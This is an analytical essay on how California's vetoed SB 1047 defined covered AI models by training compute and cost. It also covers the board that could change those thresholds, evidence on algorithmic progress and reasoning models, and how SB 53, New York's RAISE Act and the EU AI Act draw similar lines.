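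Changing the thresholds would also have affected cluster operators, who would have had to check any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. If the agency had raised the main threshold to 10^27, a customer renting enough computing power for 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have triggered those checks.

The evidence that the agency had to consider was one-sided. The first item on the list included only dangerous covered models. It left out dangerous models that were not covered, such as one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, and covered models that had proved safe. The agency could probably have considered evidence about both as scientific literature. The bill also did not specify who would decide whether a model was dangerous. The most likely sources were developers' own statements and audit reports, but a developer that admitted to an unreasonable risk could not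 lawfully have released the model.

By the first deadline, federal thresholds would have offered little guidance because Trump had revoked the order containing the 10^26 figure. International standards might have supported a lower number, since the European Union's threshold is 10^25.

The fallback to the 2024 numbers left a small gap. The fallback ended once the agency "adopted" a regulation, but regulations "adopted" under the section also needed the board's approval before they took effect. If the agency had adopted new thresholds on 15 December 2026 and the board had not voted until February, a literal reading would have had the old numbers lapse on 1 January with no new ones in force. A court would probably have kept the old numbers until the board approved the new ones.

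### The Board of Frontier Models

The board was to exist from 1 January 2026, a year before the first regulation was due.

| Who appointed the members | Seats | Required background |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | 5 | One each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
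| Speaker of the Assembly | 2 | Academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | 2 | None specified |

The agency would have written the regulations, and the board could have approved or refused them. The bill set no voting rule for the board. If a simple majority was enough, the Governor's five appointees could have approved a new threshold without the votes of the other four members.

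Members could serve for at most eight consecutive years, had to be free of outside influence, and could not take instructions from anyone. But they served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, so a governor who disliked a proposed threshold could have dismissed members the governor had appointed before they voted on it.

Members also could not have a financial interest in any company the board regulated. The industry seat would therefore have been hard to fill from the largest AI companies, whose staff usually own shares. It would more likely have gone to someone from a company too small to train covered models, or to a former employee of a large one who had sold their shares.

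### Why the Legislature added the power

Until June 2024, the bill gave no state body the power to change the compute threshold. The text of 5 June only required a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to publish guidance by July 2026 to help developers work out whether their models were covered.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection turned this guidance into a duty to issue binding regulations, because it thought the threshold of 10^26 operations could prove too high or too low. Better training data and model designs might one day make a 10^25 model capable of causing a critical harm. Or 10^26 models might prove harmless, and in five years testing them rigorously might make no sense when models of 10^27, 10^28 and 10^29 operations existed. The committee added that raising the threshold would at least keep the regulator from being overwhelmed.

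The committee's list of evidence did not fully match this reasoning. The earlier guidance was to consider the computing used for models both with and without hazardous capabilities. The committee's amendments kept only the hazardous models, although harmless 10^26 models were one of its two reasons for adding the power.

Senator Scott Wiener defended the change in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), a letter of 1 July to two investment firms. Y Combinator had objected that 10^26 might not capture the risks of future models. Wiener agreed this was a fair concern and said a flexible threshold would let the law adapt as people learned more about AI safety.

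The other firm, the venture capital investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was not persuaded. Its reply of 2 August, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), argued that technical progress would soon bring many start-ups over the thresholds. It compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would apply to today's smartphones. But it also objected to letting the Division change the thresholds, because the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the process.

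These two complaints are hard to reconcile, since the obvious way to fix outdated thresholds is to let someone raise them. The bill did contain requirements, and the committee had called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained", but phrases like "technological developments" would still have allowed a wide range of thresholds. The firm had a stronger point about fine-tuning, for which the bill set no minimum cost until Wiener added the $10 million condition later in August.

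The August amendments also dropped the planned Division. According to Calvin, critics had worried about "excessive institutional overhead", so Wiener moved its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the AI company Anthropic had asked for this change, and that the commentators Tyler Cowen and Dean Ball had warned that a new regulator would look for things to regulate.

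The board grew from five members to nine at the same time. The committee had created it in June because the Division would decide both whom the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it, and members with different perspectives might keep those decisions fair. Three of the original five members were to come from the open-source community, industry and academia, and the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee were to choose one each. The August version added experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, who would have been better able to judge whether a model posed a significant risk.

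The 3 July text of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* required the Division to publish the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts every year. The final text did not give this job to anyone, so developers would have had to calculate the amounts themselves.

The July text also still required the definition to apply to models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm. The final text changed this to "significant risk". The change matters because some models always pose the greatest risk, even if every model is safe, so the old wording could have justified regulating the largest models indefinitely. If thirty models were dangerous, it could also have justified covering only the worst few. The new wording made coverage depend on how dangerous the models actually were, which suited the committee's two scenarios better than the committee's own wording had.

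### What the agency could change

A new model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test. The smallest training run that the bill covered was therefore whichever of these was larger:

- the agency's compute threshold
- the number of operations that $100 million would buy

If 10^18 operations cost $2, which is close to the price on B200 chips in December 2026, $100 million buys 5 × 10^25 operations.

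If the compute threshold had been raised to 10^27 operations, the cost test would have made no difference, because a training run of that size costs $2 billion. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations for $1 billion would have been covered in 2026 but not after the change.

**Left at 10^26.** A run of this size costs $200 million. The compute test still decides which models are covered, and nothing changes.

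If the agency lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, a run of that size would cost only $20 million, so the $100 million cost test would determine which models above the threshold were covered. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations for $140 million would become covered, but one trained with 3 × 10^25 for $60 million would not. The smallest covered run would only halve, from 10^26 to about 5 × 10^25 operations, even though the threshold had fallen by a factor of ten.

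The table gives the smallest covered run at this price and two lower ones.

| Price of 10^18 operations | Lowered to 10^25 | Left at 10^26 | Raised to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $1 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| $2 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |

Mowshowitz argued in August 2024 that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The agency could set lower numbers, but he meant that doing so would not bring in any more models, because he expected 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by 2027. The middle row shows the break-even price, at which 10^26 operations cost $100 million. This is roughly what Foley (2024) took computing to cost that summer. At that price or below, Mowshowitz was right about new models.

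At late 2026 prices he was wrong, though only by a factor of about two. The agency could have extended coverage to models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, but if chip rents had halved the following year, new models of that size would no longer have been covered, even with no change in the regulations.

The agency had more room to lower the fine-tuning threshold. At $2 per 10^18 operations, $10 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the 2024 threshold. Even at Foley's price it buys 10^25, or a third. Both amounts are far more than it takes to fine-tune a model on a few hundred thousand tokens, which had worried the committee, so the agency could not have lowered the threshold enough to cover that case.

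Lowering the main threshold could also have affected models that developers had already trained. Mowshowitz dismissed this fear, except perhaps for one or two existing models that had cost more than $100 million, but there could have been more such models by 2027. Suppose a developer had trained a model in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 operations for $160 million, and the agency then lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^25. The model would have become covered, because the definition had no exception for older models. Its developer could no longer have met the duties that applied before training, but would presumably have owed annual statements and incident reports from then on.

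The dollar amounts did not limit how far the agency could raise the thresholds. An agency that disliked the law could have proposed a threshold of 10^29 operations, which would have exempted every model anyone was likely to train, since that much compute would have cost $200 billion at $2 per 10^18 operations. The board could have refused, and a court might have found that the threshold left out models posing a significant risk. Mowshowitz considered a similar abuse of the fine-tuning threshold and thought it would matter little, because an original developer would not be liable for harm that its model had not materially enabled. His reasoning does not apply to the main threshold, because raising it would have removed the developer's duties altogether.

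### The case for and against fixed dollar amounts

Fixed amounts gave small companies certainty. A start-up planning to spend $40 million on training could be sure that no regulation would make its model a covered model. If the agency had controlled the dollar amounts too, the start-up would have had to follow the rulemaking every year, and its investors would have had to allow for the chance of new duties. Fixed amounts also left elected legislators to decide whether the law should reach smaller companies. In an informal survey that Mowshowitz cited, however, only about a quarter of respondents were confident that the $100 million threshold could not be lowered.

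The drawback is that the agency could not extend the law to a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Suppose that in March 2027 researchers find that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for $60 million, can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The agency could lower the compute threshold to 10^25, but the model would still have cost too little to be covered. Only a new statute could cover it. The Legislature took almost seven months to pass SB 1047, which the Governor then vetoed.

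The committee had foreseen that the Legislature might need to lower the $100 million threshold if computing got cheaper, but the threshold was already too high to cover the committee's own example of a dangerous model, one trained with 10^25 operations. At Foley's price, such a model cost about $10 million to train in 2024. It would cost $100 million only if the price were $10 per 10^18 operations, about five times the level of late 2026.

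The Legislature could have kept most of the certainty and still allowed for emergencies. For example, it could have let the agency lower the $100 million figure for one year, with the board's approval, after publishing evidence that cheaper models were dangerous. The change would have lapsed after that year unless the Legislature confirmed it. Start-ups would have lost their absolute guarantee, but would have faced new duties only with evidence that models as cheap as theirs could cause a critical harm.

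## Do training size and cost pick out the dangerous models?

A law that covers only AI models that are expensive to train would miss any dangerous model that is cheap to train. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this concern in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that a law focused only on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He described the key question as whether to set the threshold by the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or to evaluate a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors".

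He also faulted the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether people used the system in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed that California needed safety protocols before a catastrophe happened.

The complaint about basic functions is weak where mass casualties are concerned, because a general-purpose model that writes shopping lists for one customer can help another write malware. The complaint about smaller models is more serious, but Newsom named no such model. His veto also left both small and large models without the bill's duties, so on its own this complaint is a better argument for a wider law than for no law.

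The bill's definitions make sense if four things are true:

1. A model's capability to cause critical harm rises with the compute used to train it.
2. Developers can work out that compute before training, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.
3. A high cost threshold spares small developers.
4. Tests of size and cost are good enough as a first filter, because later duties make the developer assess the real risk.

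### Does danger rise with training compute?

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, defends this idea in detail. The paper links compute to risk in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data, and researchers have found regular patterns, called scaling laws, in this relationship. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more dangerous purposes and will rely on it more heavily.

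The links between training compute, capability and risk are all inexact. A model's loss can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, though still the best available for a first look.

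The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. She added that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other figure. Her evidence included a public leaderboard of open models, where the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

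These comparisons are weaker evidence against a compute threshold than they seem, because they count parameters rather than training operations. At about six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion tokens takes the same number. Some small models are strong partly because their developers trained them on more data.

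Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer that cuts compute to avoid a law also gets a weaker model. Hooker's examples mostly compare models built with different data and methods, so both sides can be right.

They are defending different claims, though. The first is that the most capable models at any given time are usually among those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, relied on this claim to argue that new dangers would probably appear first in the largest models. The second is that a particular number of training operations marks a lasting level of ability. SB 1047 needed something close to the second claim, because its threshold was a number, not a ranking.

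### How quickly smaller runs catch up

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which closely agree that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because one of the estimates measures how efficiently people run models, whereas the threshold concerns training. That estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which took the falling price of running open-weight models and divided out the effect of cheaper hardware.

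Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. One of his simpler comparisons gives a twofold to fivefold improvement a year, near the lower end of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

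The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached its figure by listing, for each level of a capability index, the models that had reached that level with the least compute to date. Its author fitted a line through each list and averaged the slopes, weighting them by judgement. Epoch AI's Ho warned that such lines often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd figures, such as 30,000 times a year.

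The table starts with a model trained using 10^26 operations and shows what matching that model would take two years later. It prices 10^18 operations at $2.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Operations needed after two years | Cost | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | $50 million | Low end of Epoch AI's range |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $22 million | Close to the older estimates |
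| 10 times | 10^24 | $2 million | Epoch AI's best guess |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | $56,000 | MIRI |

Every row is below both of the bill's thresholds for a new model, so the wide disagreement about the rate hardly affects the result. Within two years, a developer could match the performance of a model at the 10^26 threshold without having any duties under the bill. The "similar performance" wording that Senator Scott Wiener dropped in June 2024 would have accounted for this decline.

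*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) is more favourable to thresholds based on size. It finds that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more in larger runs. In the experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress works this way, small developers benefit least from it.

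But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the paper extrapolated to 10^23. It also did not test the effects of better data or of training after the first long run. Its results still imply an improvement of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 operations, close to the first row of the table.

Better data includes text written by stronger models, as in distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. A law could also count the larger model's operations, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends, to stop developers from leaving out much of the compute they used. That helps when one company trains both models, but it is harder to apply when a small developer trains on the output of someone else's model and does not know how much compute went into it.

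The start-up Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reported matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations and for about $500,000. A larger run costing about $4 million produced a model that was better at predicting unseen text than any publicly available open base model. By Magic's scaling laws, a model this capable would otherwise have cost more than $100 million. The $4 million model would have fallen far below SB 1047's cost threshold.

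A model that predicts text well may still be far from able to help someone build a weapon. Most of these estimates use general tests of knowledge and reasoning. They show that cheaper models are becoming capable, but that is only indirect evidence that these models are becoming dangerous.

Newsom's specialised models raise a separate problem, because a model for one field may never need much compute. Hooker noted that one protein model, xTrimoPGLM, had used six times the federal threshold for biological models, which was 10^23 operations. At $2 per 10^18 operations, that run would cost about $1.2 million. But she thought such models did not appear decidedly riskier than earlier ones, and suggested that the threshold might be too low. So a specialised model can fall far below SB 1047's thresholds, but this example gives no reason to think it would be as dangerous as the largest general models.

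### Computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more calculation each time someone uses it. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, used these models as their main evidence against compute thresholds. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, and coding skill matters for cyberattacks. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 at both.

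Ball and Ramakrishnan thought SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Microsoft researchers suggested in a paper that the model had about 100 billion parameters, but cautioned that the figure could be wrong. If the figure is right and the model is dense, reaching 10^26 operations would have taken about 167 trillion training tokens, compared with the 13 trillion listed for GPT-4 in leaked specifications.

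Heim and Koessler cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run, including longer reasoning and access to tools, can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the bill's threshold. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, put the gain from reasoning at roughly 100,000 times. That figure can't be assumed to hold for every subject, because the advantage of OpenAI's o1 was greatest in quantitative subjects such as mathematics and coding.

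Longer reasoning costs money each time the model runs, which limits what a small attacker can do with it. The companies with the largest models can use the same methods, so the largest models may well remain the most capable. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough for the attack, and may need to run it only a few times.

Later measurements confirm that compute has become a less reliable guide. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the top score on an index combining many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models drove it.

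Training compute also doesn't always increase from one of a company's models to the next. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, GPT-5 used less than its predecessor because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training on a smaller model. Doing the same with a larger model would have required more data and testing than OpenAI had time for while competing with its rivals. Epoch AI thought this would probably not happen again with GPT-6.

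Epoch AI still describes scale as the dominant cause of progress, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The first claim therefore holds as a rough ranking of models at a given time, but it is not a good reason to think that models below 10^26 operations will stay safe.

### What a developer can know before training

Some of SB 1047's duties would have applied before training started, when developers could not yet test the model, so the bill needed a criterion for coverage that they could apply by then.

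The experts whom Newsom asked for advice after the veto recognised this advantage in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. They pointed out that a duty is difficult to impose if it applies before anyone can measure whether the threshold has been met. Developers estimate compute in advance for their own budgets, while test results come after training and user numbers come later still.

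Training compute is becoming harder to define. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the first long training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the compute used. By the summer of 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the later stages of training, and many observers expected the share to grow. Counting only the first run made little difference in 2024, but it would now leave out much of the training that makes a reasoning model capable.

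Ball and Ramakrishnan also raised two cases that SB 1047's drafters did not address. A model might keep learning after release, so that training never clearly ends. Or a covered model might produce a much more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. They accepted that a legislature could answer such questions, but expected states to give different answers.

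Most of these problems change the count only modestly, while the largest models differ from ordinary ones by a factor of ten or more, so the problems matter mainly to developers near the threshold. Continual learning could be an exception, because a popular model might do more computing after release than before it.

Outsiders also need a way to check how much compute a developer used. Heim and Koessler saw this as a strength of compute as a measure, because a cloud provider can see how much a customer uses without seeing the model. SB 1047's duties on cluster operators followed the same idea, but those duties concerned customers, and several of the largest developers train in their own data centres. Bommasani and colleagues cited an earlier New York policy on AI to warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may conclude that it does not.

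The second claim is sound, within limits. Compute is the best available measure at this stage, though it needs a more careful definition than SB 1047 gave it. But a developer that knows its model's training compute still does not know what the model will be able to do. Hooker stressed that researchers had been poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. Caputo (2025) thought regulators could roughly predict the size of an advance as long as progress came from ever larger initial training runs, but saw growing evidence that this period was ending.

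### Sparing small developers

The cost test would have exempted small companies, as intended, and the gap between them and the largest developers has widened since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training leading models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, if training a leading model cost $100 million in 2024, training its equivalent in 2026 would cost about $1.2 billion.

Dean Ball raised an earlier objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that thresholds give developers another incentive to find ways of using less compute, which speeds up the progress that makes the thresholds obsolete. The incentive is real but probably small compared with the commercial one, since a company that can train the same model for half the price already has a strong reason to do so.

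The cost test would spare small developers, who are less able to afford the bill's duties, but that is a separate aim from finding dangerous models. Bommasani and colleagues used the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that a small organisation can build an influential and potentially risky model. The cost test would exempt such a company whether or not its model was safe.

### How good does a first filter have to be?

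Heim and Koessler wanted compute to pick out models for closer examination, and capability tests, not compute, to determine which safety measures a developer must take. The cruder the metric, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Regulators could require some precautions at once, but should let a developer drop them if they proved unnecessary.

SB 1047 followed this advice in part. Its most severe consequence, the ban on release, depended on an assessment of the model's risk rather than its size. But a developer whose model turned out to be harmless would still have had to undergo annual audits and submit statements of compliance. Earlier versions of the bill exempted models that were plainly behind the leading ones, but the final text dropped this exemption without replacing it.

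Critics usually object that size tests catch harmless models. This will happen more often as models grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the largest training runs had probably already passed 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan feared that regulators with few technical staff would spend their time on models that no longer posed unusual risks. A second stage of assessment can correct this mistake, at some expense.

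The bill's later duties cannot catch a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because its developer never has to assess it. The threshold therefore needs to miss very few dangerous models, and the evidence on efficiency and reasoning suggests that 10^26 operations and $100 million would miss more each year. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a regulator must keep lowering the threshold until dangerous training runs are small enough to take place on computers that nobody monitors.

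SB 1047's second test, a dollar threshold for training cost, made this problem worse. The cost of a run is roughly its number of operations multiplied by a price, so the threshold added no independent evidence about danger. Because a model had to meet both tests to be covered, the second could only exclude more models. To cover capable small models, the bill would have needed a different kind of second test and a rule that meeting either test was enough.

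The fourth claim was reasonable for the models of 2024, when the threshold was just above the largest known training runs and no smaller model had shown hazardous capabilities. It has since become harder to defend. The filter still works fairly well for finding the companies most likely to produce the next dangerous model, but not for finding every model that could cause a critical harm.

### Other ways to choose what a law covers

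Bommasani and colleagues divided possible thresholds into four kinds. The examples in the table are theirs.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Before training | Small companies can build powerful models |
| Resources | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Weak guide to risk |
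| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

They recommended choosing the measure that fits the purpose of the law and advised against using compute alone. If a law used compute at all, they thought it should be an easy first screen. They also wanted regulators to be able to replace the measure itself, which SB 1047's planned updates did not allow. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, broadly agreed in its comments on a draft, preferring compute combined with other measures to any threshold based on the company.

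Capability tests come closest to what Newsom asked for. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, has proposed that Congress have a federal centre develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could cover a dangerous model that cost $4 million and leave out a harmless one that cost $400 million. But the tests would come too late for duties that apply before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also pointed out that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look.

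The tests would also need to be specific. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. A regulator worried about cyberattacks who used the overall score could rank the two models wrongly.

**The number of users** can help identify models whose faults would do widespread damage because millions of people and businesses depend on them. The European Union already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. But the count is nearly useless for judging the risk from biological weapons, because one user is enough to cause the harm.

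Hooker preferred a threshold that would cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures instead of compute alone. The threshold would adjust to progress without new legislation. However, it would always cover some models even if all were safe, and a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered until it saw what its competitors released.

### Rules for companies instead of models

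Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted coverage to depend on which company was doing the work. In their sample wording, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company has duties for all its risky activities, so the small size of o1-mini would not exempt OpenAI.

This approach avoids many of the problems in SB 1047's definitions. Nobody has to decide whether a fine-tuned version is a new model or whether synthetic data counts towards its training. The law can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as an employee stealing a secret training method, or hundreds of small models working together on a task. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, so the threshold should need fewer updates.

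The California report's caution about company thresholds applies only partly to this proposal. Bommasani and colleagues mainly criticised general measures such as headcount, which can miss a small AI laboratory and catch a large manufacturer that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on spending on AI research would exclude that manufacturer, but it would still miss a laboratory that achieves a great deal with little money.

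A company could try to evade regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They were more concerned about the danger from models well behind the leading ones. If such models could help people make biological weapons, a rule for the largest companies would not be enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted they had no very good answer to this.

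They also described a compromise in which a company comes under the law by training a single model with 10^26 operations, or by spending $100 million on the computing for one, and then has duties across its whole business. Compute still identifies the leading developers well, and the company-wide duties would cover their smaller models too. Since the proposal keeps SB 1047's thresholds, it would have required little new measurement.

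A start-up that trained a dangerous model for $4 million would have no duties under either version. California's legislators recognised this gap a year after the veto. *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

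## How SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU drew the same lines

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed a narrower law by the same senator. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of a dangerous model.

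New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendments became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026), and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

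The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, so the Act's definitions don't derive from the Californian bill. But they cover many of the same issues, sometimes more fully.

### The compute test

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but limited the term "frontier model" to foundation models, which the law defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A protein model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have met SB 1047's compute threshold but would probably fall outside SB 53, because it is not general in this sense.

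The law also settled whether to count computing used after the first training run, which SB 1047 had left open. The count includes the first run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model. The words "computing for" probably also cover the operations the model uses to generate its attempts during reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention training text that another model wrote beforehand.

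New York's original act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same number of operations but, like SB 1047, covered any kind of AI model. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) replaced this with California's definition almost word for word and added one limit, that the model must be developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

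The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes, which is a tenth of the American figure. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the European threshold but well below the American ones. The AI Act also counts more of the computation used to develop a model. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, includes synthetic data generation in the total, along with pre-training and fine-tuning.

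The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has a different legal effect from California's 10^26. The act presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which would make it a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but the provider (the act's word for the responsible company) can argue that its model is an exception. SB 1047's final text gave developers no way to do that after the Assembly removed the limited duty exemption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. It could therefore regulate a dangerous model trained with little compute, which officials in California and New York cannot do under their compute tests.

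### Forecasting the total

SB 1047 did not specify when a developer had to foresee that its run would pass 10^26 operations. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or "intends to use" enough computing power to pass that threshold. If a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and later decides to extend it to 1.05 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, or at the latest when the total passes the threshold.

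A late change of plan also matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53 does not require a safety protocol for a particular model before training starts. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model.

In the European Union, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the AI Act's recitals, early notice is possible because training a general-purpose model takes a lot of planning, including the allocation of computing, so the provider can know the likely total amount of computing before training ends.

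### From training cost to revenue

SB 53 has no training-cost test, so developers don't need to look up the price of renting chips to determine whether a model is covered. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $97 million is a frontier model under SB 53, but SB 1047 would not have covered it because its training cost was slightly below that bill's threshold.

California instead divided developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It has to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries about the internal use of its models. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only a basic transparency report covering, for example, the model's intended uses and supported languages.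 It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

A company with no revenue still has some duties once it trains a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) therefore puts it too strongly when it summarises the revenue test by saying that neither state's law is "scoped to apply to small developers".

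SB 53 still relied on compute alone when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it for a hearing on 16 July (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and by September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) listed the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

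Revenue is much easier to determine than the market price of a training run, and a company will have a good idea at the start of each year whether it is over the threshold. But a revenue test puts the heaviest duties on different companies. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors and spends $400 million on one training run would have had every duty in SB 1047, but it has only the lighter duties under SB 53 if it has sold little so far. An established company with $600 million in revenue from other products has all of SB 53's duties as soon as it starts training a frontier model, because the law doesn't require the revenue to come from AI.

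The affiliate rule stops a large company from avoiding the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with no sales. But the rule depends on control, so a large technology company's minority stake in a start-up would not by itself make the investor's revenue count toward the threshold.

### New York's version of the cost test

New York's original act kept SB 1047's cost test of more than $100 million but improved some of the wording. It used average "published" market prices in the United States, whereas SB 1047 referred only to average market prices. It also limited the calculation to the "final training run", which plainly excluded a run that the developer had abandoned. For models trained in stages, however, "final" could mean the whole process that produced the released weights or only its last stage.

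The duties applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The second condition added almost nothing for an ordinary frontier model, because a model only qualified if it cost more than $100 million to train.

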